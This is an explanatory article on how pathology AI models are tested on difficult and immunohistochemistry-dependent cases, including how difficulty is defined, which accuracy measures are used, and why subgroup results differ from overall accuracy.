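# How pathology AI is tested on difficult cases and cases that need immunohistochemistry, and why subgroup results differ from overall accuracy

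## What is immunohistochemistry for, and how is a pathology AI scored?

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan the slides, and researchers have trained AI models on the scans to detect cancer, grade it, or predict which proteins a tumor carries. A study of such a model usually reports one accuracy figure for its whole test set, which combines easy slides with slides that the pathologist was unsure about until a further test came back. That test is often immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to show whether a particular protein is present in the tissue. A second opinion is most useful on the slides that leave pathologists unsure, and a model's overall accuracy can be a poor measure of how well it does on them.

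### From biopsy to diagnosis

Prostate biopsies are a good example of the problem because doubt about the diagnosis is common and the test that resolves it is fairly simple. A urologist takes needle cores from a man's prostate when a blood test, rectal examination or MRI scan raises suspicion of cancer. At Frankfurt University Hospital, urologists normally took 12 cores, each 15 to 22 mm long, plus at least two from any suspicious spot on MRI, according to *Immunohistochemistry for Prostate Biopsy* (Mandel, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021).

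*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes what the laboratory does next. Formaldehyde fixes the tissue by cross-linking its proteins, which stops decay. Technicians then replace the water in the tissue with paraffin wax and set it in a wax block. They shave sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimeter thick from the block and mount them on glass. Sections this thin are almost transparent, so technicians stain them with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, which turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner can then turn the slide into a whole-slide image, which for a large sample may measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and take up over 10 gigabytes.

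The pathologist looks for a combination of signs of cancer. In the common type of prostate cancer, the glands are small and crowded and push into the surrounding tissue, and their cells have large nuclei with prominent nucleoli. The pathologist orders IHC when only some of these signs are present, when all of them are present but in too few glands to be sure, or when the glands look shrunken in a way that is probably harmless.

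Chatrian, Colling and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, recorded why three specialists at a British teaching hospital ordered immunohistochemistry (IHC). The specialists marked 641 foci, the small areas of tissue that had prompted an order. In 231, the pathologist already thought the focus was cancer but wanted confirmation because it was very short or looked unusual. IHC led to a cancer diagnosis in 210 of these. The other 410 were mostly odd-looking glands, probable atrophy, or a few suspicious glands, and only 39 proved to be cancer. An IHC-dependent case, one in which the pathologist ordered IHC before giving a final diagnosis, can therefore be almost certainly cancer, almost certainly benign, or uncertain.

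### What the stain shows

Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells, which cancer usually lacks. Basal cells can be hard to pick out on H&E, but antibodies against p63 or high-molecular-weight cytokeratin, two proteins they contain, stain them, typically brown. A brown rim around a suspicious gland suggests that it is benign, and a missing rim suggests cancer. Laboratories often add an antibody against AMACR, an enzyme that most prostate cancers produce in large amounts, so that the pathologist has a positive sign of cancer as well as the absence of basal cells.

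The rule has exceptions in both directions. *Diagnostic utility of α-methylacyl CoA racemase (P504S) & HMWCK* notes that relying on basal-cell markers means diagnosing cancer from an absence of staining, and that 5% to 23% of benign glands may show no basal-cell staining either. In up to half of cases of adenosis, a benign growth that mimics cancer, some glands also fail to stain. A few cancers do stain for basal-cell markers, as Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*. The pathologist therefore has to read the IHC slide together with the H&E slide, and some cases stay unresolved even then.

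Still, IHC changes many diagnoses. Mandel and colleagues studied 185 Frankfurt patients whose biopsies showed cancer and whose IHC supported that diagnosis. IHC had changed the biopsy result for 81 of them. In 55, the finding changed from precancerous or suspicious to cancer, and in 26, it changed from cancer on one side of the prostate to cancer on both. In another 142 patients, IHC helped the pathologist rule out cancer.

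### How often laboratories order it, and what it costs

In Frankfurt, 350 of 606 biopsies (58%) had IHC. At the British hospital, 380 of 974 cases (39%) did. Blilie and colleagues report that three laboratories, in Norway, France and Switzerland, used IHC for 56%, 58% and 38% of patients, but only 20%, 22% and 7% of slides. The patient rates are higher because one doubtful core out of a dozen is enough to put a patient in the IHC group. Counting patients can therefore make these cases look much more common than counting slides does.

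The use of IHC also varies with the final diagnosis. *Immunohistochemistry Use by Diagnostic Category and Pathologist* (2020) covers 4,477 sets of prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Pathologists ordered IHC for 93% of the sets they finally called suspicious, 78% of those with the lowest grade of cancer, and 42% of the benign ones. These rates differed widely between individual pathologists.

Ordering IHC means recutting the block, staining the new section and waiting, usually for one to three days. In the audit by Chatrian and colleagues, cases with IHC took an average of 7 days and 10 hours from arrival to final report, compared with 4 days and 5 hours for the rest. The pathologist's own time was 33.4 minutes, compared with 17.9. Some of that difference would remain even if IHC were instant, because these cases are harder. Chatrian and colleagues estimated that handling the case twice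 adds about 11 minutes.

Estimates of the price of a stain vary. Chatrian and colleagues assumed £11 per slide, while Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, used €50 per stain. One biopsy set can need several stains, and the 4,418 sets read by the busier pathologists in the two-hospital study averaged 5.6 each.

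Some laboratories avoid the wait by staining every prostate biopsy in advance, though Flach and colleagues note that this often costs more than the laboratory receives for the whole specimen. The practice was once rare; Varma, Berney and colleagues (2013) surveyed 241 European laboratories in *Prostate needle biopsy processing* and found only two that did it routinely. In laboratories that stain every biopsy, the presence of an IHC slide doesn't indicate whether the pathologist was in doubt.

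### From image to score to call

A whole-slide image is too large for most neural networks to process at once, so software first discards the empty background and cuts the tissue into small square tiles. In the model that Blilie and colleagues tested, each tile was 256 pixels wide, or about a quarter of a millimeter. A network called an encoder converts each tile into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. Developers can train the encoder for the specific task or take it from a foundation model, a model pretrained on very many slides. Another network then weights the tiles and combines them into a single score between 0 and 1 for the slide. This approach, called multiple instance learning, lets developers train on slides labeled only "cancer" or "benign", so nobody has to outline the tumor. A threshold determines whether the score counts as positive or negative, so a slide that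 scores 0.3 is negative at a threshold of 0.5 but positive at a threshold of 0.01.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers mark those calls right or wrong by comparing them with a reference standard, a diagnosis they treat as correct. Blilie and colleagues used the original pathologist's diagnosis, which was made with both H&E and IHC. The reference standard can differ between tasks within one study. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked calls on frozen sections, the quick slides made during an operation, against the slower and better paraffin sections that followed. For cancer detection on needle biopsies, they used the biopsy diagnosis itself.

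The reference standard can also be uncertain. Blilie and colleagues had two pathologists re-examine 22 slides that were counted as cancers the model missed at a threshold of 0.5. The pathologists agreed that most of the slides did not support a definite cancer diagnosis, even after IHC, so some of the model's counted errors were on slides where experts would also have hesitated.

The usual accuracy measures all come from comparing calls or scores with the reference standard. Take an invented test set of 200 slides, 50 with cancer and 150 benign:

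| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls positive | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Model calls negative | 5 | 120 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

These counts give six of the seven common measures:

| Measure | Definition | Here | Needs a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cancers that the model calls positive | 45/50 = 90% | Yes |
| Specificity | Share of benign slides that the model calls negative | 120/150 = 80% | Yes |
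| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive calls that are correct | 45/75 = 60% | Yes |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of negative calls that are correct | 120/125 = 96% | Yes |
| Accuracy | Share of all calls that are correct | 165/200 = 82.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV | 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72 | Yes |
| AUROC | Probability that a random cancer slide scores higher than a random benign one | Needs the scores themselves | No |

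Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the counts, so adding more benign slides of the same kind would change neither. The predictive values use the rows, so they change with the proportion of cancers in the set, as do accuracy and F1. F1 also leaves out the 120 benign slides that the model classified correctly.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model's scores separate cancer slides from benign ones. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the share of cancer-benign pairs in which the cancer slide has the higher score. Pairing each of the 50 cancer slides with each of the 150 benign ones gives 7,500 pairs. If the cancer slide scores higher in 6,900 of them, the AUROC is 6,900/7,500, or 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives about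 0.5. Studies with more than two diagnostic classes often report a macro-AUC, the average of the AUROCs for the separate classes.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so changing the threshold doesn't affect it. Suppose a lower threshold catches all 50 cancers but flags 60 benign slides. Sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity drops to 60%, PPV drops to 45%, and the AUROC is still 0.92. A laboratory has to run the model at one threshold, and AUROC alone cannot be used to determine how many cancers the model would miss there.

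A model with a moderate AUROC can still miss most positive cases at a given threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* (Atiya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two foundation models could predict from H&E slides if a breast cancer was positive for HER2, a growth-factor receptor that some drugs target. The models had moderate AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.71, but at the default threshold of 0.5, each found fewer than one in ten of the HER2-positive cancers. Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because 545 of the 691 slides were HER2-negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have been 79% accurate.

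### Diagnosing a case that needed IHC, and predicting an IHC result

IHC plays different roles in the HER2 experiment and in a doubtful prostate biopsy, although the literature uses similar language for both. With the prostate biopsy, the model has to distinguish cancer from benign tissue on a slide where the pathologist wanted more evidence. The IHC order marks the case as hard, and the result is one part of the reference standard. With HER2, the model has to predict the IHC result itself, so that result is most or all of the reference standard. The order doesn't mean the diagnosis was in doubt, because laboratories routinely test breast cancers for HER2 and for the estrogen and progesterone receptors to choose treatment. A slide can be easy to diagnose as cancer and still give no clear visual clue to the tumor's receptor status.

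Scores for the two tasks are not comparable. The better of Atiya and colleagues' two models reached an AUROC of 0.885 for estrogen receptor status, but that score does not measure whether either model could tell cancer from a benign mimic.

Xu and colleagues did both kinds of test with one breast model, BRAVE. In one, the model had to find leftover cancer in frozen sections from the edges of removed tissue, in cases where the pathologist had needed IHC. In the other, it had to predict estrogen receptor status from biopsies whose H&E slides pathologists had found insufficiently clear. They reported a macro-AUC of 0.828 on these biopsies, against 0.829 for the full cohort. Because the task was to predict receptor status, the biopsy result doesn't show how well the model handles hard diagnoses.

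Chatrian and colleagues built a model to predict whether a pathologist would order IHC, so that the laboratory could start the stain early. Their reference standard was the pathologist's decision. On new slides, the AUROC was 0.98 against one specialist's decisions, 0.74 against another's and 0.68 against a third's. These scores measure how well the model predicts a particular pathologist's ordering habits, and don't measure whether it can identify cancer.

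### Internal and external validation

Researchers test a model on patients whose slides were not used to train it. In internal validation, the test slides come from the same laboratory as the training slides, and often from the same scanner. In external validation, they come from a different laboratory. Staining and scanners vary between laboratories, so external results are usually a better guide to how a model will perform in a new hospital.

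Scores are often lower on slides from hospitals that did not supply the training data. *Enabling DCIS subtyping* describes models that predict receptor status in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer still confined to the milk ducts. For the estrogen receptor, the AUROC was 0.90 on Dutch slides like those used in training and 0.80 on British ones. In *Breast Cancer Hormone Receptor Status Determination from H&E-Stained Biopsy Images*, the AUROC at an outside hospital in Japan with a different scanner was 0.70 for the estrogen receptor and 0.50 for HER2, which is no better than chance. Some models do better on outside data. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, a review, cites estrogen receptor results of 0.89 to 0.97 across independent cohorts.

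External tests on IHC-dependent cases are rarer than external tests in general, partly because records of IHC use are poor. Blilie and colleagues had slides from 15 groups of patients in 11 countries, but only three groups had reliable information on which slides had gone for IHC. One of those three came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides.

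## How do researchers decide which cases are difficult?

Researchers need a rule for deciding which cases are difficult. One is to choose cases for which a pathologist ordered IHC, and there are at least six others. These rules select different cases, and some raise or lower the model's score through the choice of cases alone.

| A case counts as difficult if... | What the rule captures | What it misses | Likely effect on results |
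|---|---|---|---|
| the pathologist ordered IHC | Doubt at the time of diagnosis, or a habit of double-checking | Confident errors | Raises the model's score where pathologists order freely |
| the report contains words such as "immunohistochemistry required" | Doubt that the pathologist wrote down | Unwritten doubt and confident errors | Varies with reporting style |
| the pathologist deferred the diagnosis | Strong doubt | Milder doubt and confident errors | Lowers the score, unless unresolved cases drop out |
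| unaided readers often got it wrong | Errors, including confident ones | Cases that would fool other readers | Exaggerates any later improvement by the same readers |
| experts disagreed | Borderline appearances | Errors that all the experts share | Lowers the score if the experts' majority is the reference standard |
| the lesion is rare | Gaps in the training data | Common lesions that look alike | Usually lowers the score |
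| the model got it wrong | That model's weaknesses | Everything that the model got right | Guarantees a low score |

### IHC orders

Blilie and colleagues took an order for basal-cell IHC as a sign that the pathologist could not settle the diagnosis on H&E alone. This rule is useful because the pathologist decides during routine work, without any influence from the model being tested. Researchers have to specify the stain, because pathologists also order IHC to find out which organ a cancer came from, sometimes when nobody doubts that it is cancer.

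An IHC order doesn't show how uncertain the pathologist was. Among the foci that Chatrian and colleagues sorted by the reason for ordering IHC, it confirmed cancer in 168 of 187 very short stretches of convincing cancer (90%), 20 of 67 foci with only a couple of suspicious glands (30%), and 6 of 144 that looked odd but probably benign (4%). IHC often only confirmed what the pathologist already thought. *Less Stain, More Gain*, an article about the Blilie study for a wider audience, attributes this to caution, since pathologists often order IHC even when they strongly suspect a biopsy is benign.

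How often pathologists order IHC also varies widely, even within one institution. Al Diffalha, Shaar and colleagues (2017), in *Immunohistochemistry in the workup of prostate biopsies*, reviewed 2,652 cases at an academic center and found that individual pathologists used IHC in 23% to 51% of their cases. Most of this use was consistent with published recommendations, which 85% of the cases with IHC met. In *Immunohistochemistry Use by Diagnostic Category and Pathologist*, the average number of stains per case ranged from 0.9 to 15.2 across 35 pathologists. Use fell at both hospitals in that study over the last four years, but at the end one was still staining 73% of cases and the other 45%.

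Expertise does not consistently explain the variation. Specialists in urological pathology ordered more IHC than their colleagues in a study by Al Diffalha et al., but less in *Patterns in immunohistochemical usage in extended core prostate biopsies*, a study of 618 biopsies by Plourde, Gross et al.

Some of these differences could arise because some pathologists receive harder biopsies than others. Chatrian and colleagues controlled for this by showing three specialists from one hospital the same 222 slides and asking which ones needed IHC. The specialists agreed on only 61% to 64% of slides, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Chatrian and colleagues suggest that fatigue, experience and personality may all affect the decision.

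Which cases count as IHC-dependent therefore varies between laboratories. Suppose a model is right on 80% of truly ambiguous slides and on 98% of slides where the pathologist only wanted reassurance. If one laboratory stains only 100 ambiguous slides, the model scores 80% on its IHC-dependent cases. If another stains 100 ambiguous slides and 100 for reassurance, the model scores 89%, although it is equally good in both places. The share of IHC slides that are benign roughly indicates how freely a laboratory orders the stains. Among the IHC slides that Blilie and colleagues collected, this share was 55% in Norway, 59% in France and 40% in Switzerland.

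IHC-dependent cases can also differ from other cases in ways that have little to do with how the glands look. In Frankfurt, Mandel and colleagues found that patients whose biopsies had IHC were more likely to have had a normal rectal examination. Among patients with cancer, those who had IHC had fewer positive cores and less tumor in them than those who did not. The cancers in such a group are mostly small, so a model's low score could simply mean that it has trouble with small cancers.

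The biggest gap in the rule is that it leaves out the errors pathologists make confidently. A pathologist who confidently mistakes a small cancer for atrophy has no reason to order IHC, so the slide goes into the "easy" group with a benign label. If the original diagnosis is also the reference standard, a model that detects the cancer is marked wrong. Results on IHC-dependent cases can show how a model handles cases where pathologists were unsure, but they reveal little about whether it would catch mistakes that pathologists don't notice.

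### Report wording and deferred diagnoses

Researchers can also search pathology reports for signs of doubt, such as a note that the H&E slide was not clear enough or that IHC was required. Xu and colleagues used routine reports to find their breast biopsies with unclear H&E slides and a second subgroup with too little tissue. Reports can reveal problems that IHC orders don't, since a pathologist may mention a tiny or damaged sample without ordering IHC.

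Identifying difficult cases from pathology reports also depends on what pathologists choose to write. One may note every hesitation, while another waits for the immunohistochemistry (IHC) result and leaves any earlier doubt out of the final report. A simple keyword search can produce false matches, such as "immunohistochemistry not required". It can also be hard to tell which slide a report refers to. In Blilie and colleagues, the Swiss laboratory's data tables recorded IHC by area of the prostate, and one area could have several slides. The researchers had to read the reports to find the right ones, and their pathologist checked about 150 scans to make sure that the numbering matched.

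A deferred diagnosis is a stronger sign of doubt than an IHC order. The pathologist either waits for more tissue, another stain or a colleague's opinion, or signs the case out as "suspicious". Far fewer cases are deferred than have IHC ordered. In the two-hospital study, "suspicious" was the worst finding in only 323 of the 4,477 biopsy sets (7%).

Some very doubtful cases never get a definite diagnosis. Al Diffalha and colleagues found that IHC led to a definite benign or malignant diagnosis in 76% of the tissue blocks that pathologists stained, leaving about a quarter unresolved. Researchers who need a definite label to score the model against have to leave such cases out or force them into one category. Xu and colleagues included only cases with a definitive final label, which simplifies scoring but excludes the cases that stayed doubtful. A model's score on the remaining difficult cases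 is then probably higher than it would be on all the cases the pathologist found difficult.

### Reader errors and disagreement

Researchers can also ask several pathologists to read the slides without help, and call a case difficult if many of them get it wrong. This can catch confident errors, provided that the reference standard comes from another source, such as IHC or later surgery. It takes far more work than searching records, and the result depends on who the readers are, because a case that trainees misread may be routine for a specialist.

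The rule also puts slides with incorrect reference labels in the difficult group. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and good readers give the true answer on those slides. All 10 will look like reader errors. If the difficult group has 50 slides, including these 10, a perfect model would score only 80% on it.

When researchers use the same readers to choose the difficult cases and to measure improvement, accuracy can rise even if nothing has changed. Any reading involves some luck, so the cases with the worst results include unlucky readings as well as hard slides. On another reading the luck will be closer to average and accuracy rises, an effect called regression to the mean.

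The effect can be large. If eight pathologists read 1,000 slides, and each has an 80% chance of being right on every slide, then no slide is harder than any other. By chance alone, about 203 slides will still get five or fewer correct answers. A researcher who calls these the difficult cases will find that the readers averaged 58% on them. If the same pathologists read the slides again, with no AI and no extra training, they will average about 80% on these cases, a gain of 22 points. On the other 797 slides, their accuracy will fall from 86% to about 80%.

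Real slides do differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller than this, but it doesn't disappear. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had no independent ratings of difficulty, so they rated cases by the unaided accuracy of the same eight pathologists whose improvement with AI they were measuring. The difficult cases showed the largest gain, some of which would have appeared without AI. Their overall result doesn't have this problem because it covers every case. Researchers can avoid the problem by having one group of readers sort the cases and measuring the improvement in another.

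Researchers can also count a case as difficult when experts disagree about it, which doesn't require a known right answer. This suits tasks such as grading, where the categories have no sharp boundaries. *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer* covers 35,258 Dutch patients. More than half of the 40 laboratories assigned grades in proportions that differed significantly from the national average, so a biopsy near the border between two grades could easily get a different grade at another laboratory.

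Researchers who use expert disagreement to identify difficult cases miss those where every expert makes the same mistake. Disagreement also limits the score a model can reach if the experts' majority view is the reference standard. When three experts split two to one, they agree with their own majority 67% of the time on average. A model that scores 67% on such cases has done as well as the experts, although the figure looks poor beside an overall accuracy of 95%.

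### Rare lesions

Researchers sometimes define difficulty by diagnosis and test a model separately on rare types of disease. This mostly checks for gaps in the training data. One of the cancers that the model in the Blilie study missed at a threshold of 0.5 was probably a ductal adenocarcinoma, a type that makes up about 0.17% of prostate cancers. The developers had not specifically trained the model to detect this type because examples are hard to find. At that rate, a hospital would need roughly 29,000 prostate cancers to collect 50 ductal ones.

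Rarity and visual difficulty are different. A rare tumor may look so distinctive that any specialist would recognize it, while atrophy is common and regularly mistaken for cancer. More training examples may fix poor results on rare lesions, but they are less likely to help when two diagnoses look the same on H&E.

### Cases the model got wrong

The most direct way to find cases that are difficult for a model is to run it and collect its errors. Those cases help researchers work out why the model fails, but its score on them doesn't measure how good it is.

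Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 slides correctly, and a researcher builds a "challenging" set from 40 of its 50 errors and 20 correct calls with scores close to the threshold. The model gets 20 of those 60 slides right, or 33%. A much worse model, with 300 errors in 1,000, would also get 33% on a set built the same way from its own results, because the selection fixes the ratio of errors to correct calls. The first set would also skew comparisons between models, since a second model that makes 50 errors on different slides would look far better than the first.

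In an early example, *Next-generation lung cancer pathology*, Kludt, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to distinguish the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.98 in six groups of surgical specimens and about 0.95 in two groups of biopsies. The researchers then put together two sets of challenging cases, one from surgery and one from biopsies. The model had misclassified about two-thirds of these cases, and the rest were borderline.

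Five pathologists who regularly worked with lung cancer read these cases on H&E alone, with IHC as the reference standard. Their accuracy ranged from 0.37 to 0.73 on the surgical cases and from 0.42 to 0.75 on the biopsies. Guessing between two types would give about 0.5, so some pathologists did no better than chance. They often disagreed with each other. Kludt and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably classify such cases without IHC.

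The experiment suggests that the model's errors were concentrated in tumors that people also find hard. Nearly all the misclassified slides showed poorly differentiated solid tumors, which have lost most of the features that distinguish the two types. But the researchers chose most of the cases because the model had failed on them, so the experiment can't show whether the pathologists were better or worse than the model. The five pathologists also read only the challenging sets, so their accuracy on ordinary cases is unknown.

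Researchers can make better use of such errors by looking for a feature they share and then testing the model on new slides that have it. "Poorly differentiated solid tumor" would work as a rule for difficulty, since a pathologist can apply it without knowing the model's output.

Cases that a model gets wrong are not always hard for people. In the Blilie study, pathologists re-examined 22 missed cancers. Most were doubtful for a person too, and one pathologist wanted IHC for 20 of the 22. However, three were high-grade cancers in crushed or folded tissue, and two pathologists independently identified all three as high-grade cancer from the H&E slides.

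### When the image may not contain the answer

Some cases may be difficult because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. More training would not help a model or a pathologist with these. The clearest attempt to find such cases comes from dermatoscopy, which uses magnified photographs of the skin. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to sort skin lesions into eight diagnoses and tested each network on images not used to train it. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen at random, all five would have misclassified about three of the same images at most.

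That alone doesn't prove that the images were ambiguous, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore showed 190 of the images to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. They mixed in 80 images that all five networks had classified correctly, randomized the order and withheld the diagnoses. In the results below, kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

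| Dermatologists' results | Images all five networks got wrong | Images all five networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the correct diagnosis (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The dermatologists' majority opinion identified 53% of the melanomas in the difficult group, compared with 90% in the other group. It missed all 14 basal cell carcinomas in the difficult group but identified five of eight in the other. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for these differences. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those diagnoses had been confirmed by examining the tissue under a microscope.

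Poor image quality explains part of the result. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and the researchers left these out when they analyzed the difficult group. They then checked the 50 images that software rated as blurriest and found another 18 of low quality. Cino and colleagues say they don't know what explains the rest.

The gap between the two groups is also wider than it would be if the controls were ordinary images, because the 80 control images were easy for every network. The panel had only six dermatologists, and in a clinic they could have examined the patient and felt the lesion. Still, they had not learned from the networks' training set, and they failed on the same images. This makes it more likely that many of these images don't show enough to settle the diagnosis, at least with current methods.

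IHC can supply information that an H&E slide of a solid lung tumor lacks, just as the biopsy contained information that the skin photograph lacked. But failure by every available reader doesn't prove that the information is missing. The model missed the three crushed prostate cancers at its usual threshold, and without the two pathologists' readings they might have looked like slides that nobody could diagnose. The networks in the skin study were all of one broad kind and were trained on one collection of images, so a different model might classify some of the 823 correctly.

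## Why can results on a subgroup differ from overall accuracy?

A model's score on IHC-dependent cases depends on how hard the images are, and also on the other cases in the test set, the threshold, and the hospitals that supplied the slides. Chance moves the score of any small subgroup, and wrong reference labels can lower it, but the causes below would remain even in a very large test set with perfect labels.

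### Case mix

Overall accuracy is an average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by the number of cases in each. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 900 routine cases and 75% of 100 IHC-dependent ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%. In a laboratory where IHC-dependent cases make up 40% of the work, the same model would score 88.8%, although its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged.

Overall accuracy mostly reflects accuracy on the larger group. If accuracy on the 100 IHC-dependent cases fell to 50%, the same as flipping a coin, overall accuracy would still be 93.2%.

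Overall sensitivity weights each subgroup by its share of the cancers, while overall specificity weights it by its share of the benign slides. If IHC-dependent slides include 10% of the cancers and 40% of the benign slides, they count four times as much toward specificity as toward sensitivity. Poor performance on those slides could then lower overall specificity noticeably but barely change overall sensitivity.

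F1 also depends on how common cancer is in the subgroup. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.90 when half the slides show cancer, but 0.64 when a tenth do. A low F1 on a subgroup may therefore mean only that the subgroup contains few cancers.

For accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, the predictive values and F1, the overall figure always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup figures. Overall AUROC can fall outside this range because it also compares slides from different subgroups.

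### The spectrum effect

A subgroup of difficult cases also leaves out most of the obvious cancers and obviously benign tissue, because pathologists usually diagnose those on H&E without ordering IHC. The remaining cancers and benign slides look more alike than those in the full test set, so the model's scores for them overlap more.

Suppose a test set has 100 cancer slides, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and 100 benign slides, 80 plainly benign and 20 that mimic cancer. The model ranks a cancer-benign pair correctly whenever at least one of the two slides is obvious, but it ranks a subtle cancer above a mimic only 75% of the time. Only 400 of the 10,000 pairs match a subtle cancer with a mimic, so the overall AUROC is 0.99. On the 40 difficult slides alone, it is 0.75. The difficult slides make up 20% of the test set, but pairs made up entirely of difficult slides are only 4% of all pairs, so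 poor performance on these slides can lower overall AUROC even less than it lowers overall accuracy.

Medical researchers recognized this problem long before they tested AI models. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can appear more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and nitro-blue tetrazolium, a test for infection. Both had seemed promising at first but later proved disappointing.

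Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test's accuracy depends on how many people in the study are close to the cutoff. Many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test has some error, which is most likely to change the result for people near the cutoff. The paper compares two simulations in which 20% of people had the disease. When many people were near the cutoff, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. When people with and without the disease were mostly far apart on the continuum, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

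Researchers can create that second situation by comparing patients who definitely have a disease with people who almost certainly don't, which is one form of case-control study. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in people with cold symptoms. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a study of the general population, it has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

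Reviews of real studies support this. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests and concluded that flawed studies may overestimate accuracy, particularly when the patients are unrepresentative. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number, was 1.4 times as high in studies that did not describe their patients as in those that did. A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, found consistent evidence that case-control designs and the severity of disease affect measured accuracy.

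Readers of pathology AI studies often can't tell how much the choice of cases raised the reported accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 studies of AI on whole-slide images. Across the 48 studies in its meta-analysis, mean sensitivity was 96.3% and mean specificity was 93.3%. But 99 of the 100 studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or a concern about applicability, and many gave unclear or incomplete details of how the researchers selected cases.

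A lower score on difficult cases isn't necessarily biased. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review, mentions a proposal to replace the term "spectrum bias" with "spectrum effect" because a result from a narrow group of patients can be valid for that group. The mistake is to apply it to a different group. An AUROC of 0.75 on subtle cancers and mimics and an AUROC of 0.99 on the full test set could both be correct.

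The gap between accuracy on IHC cases and overall accuracy can be small where pathologists often order IHC despite being nearly sure of the diagnosis. A subgroup made up mostly of these cases can be about as easy as the full test set, so a model could match its overall accuracy on the subgroup and still do poorly on the ambiguous cases.

### One threshold for every subgroup

Two subgroups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates. Suppose a model's scores for routine cancers and routine benign slides form two bell curves of equal width, with their centers two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold halfway between the centers gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The table shows how these rates change at the same threshold if both curves sit lower or higher for difficult slides.

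| Scores of difficult slides, compared with routine ones | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 0.92 | 50% | 98% |
| The same | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.92 | 98% | 50% |

In the first row, the model ranks difficult slides as well as it ranks routine ones but misses half of the cancers. In the last row, it misses hardly any, so a study that reported only sensitivity would make the model look better on difficult cases than on routine ones.

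Such shifts are plausible in prostate biopsies. A slide with only a few cancerous glands may score lower than one full of tumor, and atrophy, which can mimic cancer, may score higher than ordinary benign tissue. If scores for cancers shift down and scores for mimics shift up, the two score distributions move closer together, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC can all fall.

Thyroid needle samples are a real example of lopsided errors in a difficult subgroup. Pathologists label some samples "atypia of undetermined significance" because the cells are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model had a sensitivity of 94.7% on this group but a specificity of only 14.4%. The model flagged nearly all the cancers but also about 86% of the benign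 samples. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but these two figures don't show how many cancers the model would then have missed.

A laboratory could try to fix a shift by setting a separate threshold for difficult cases, but this works only if it can identify those cases before it uses the model's call. If it runs the model before the pathologist looks at the slide, it doesn't yet know whether the pathologist will order IHC.

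### Hospitals, scanners and specimen types

A subgroup can also differ from the rest of the test set in ways unrelated to diagnostic difficulty. If most of the slides from cases that need IHC come from one hospital, a low score on them may be due to that hospital's stain or scanner.

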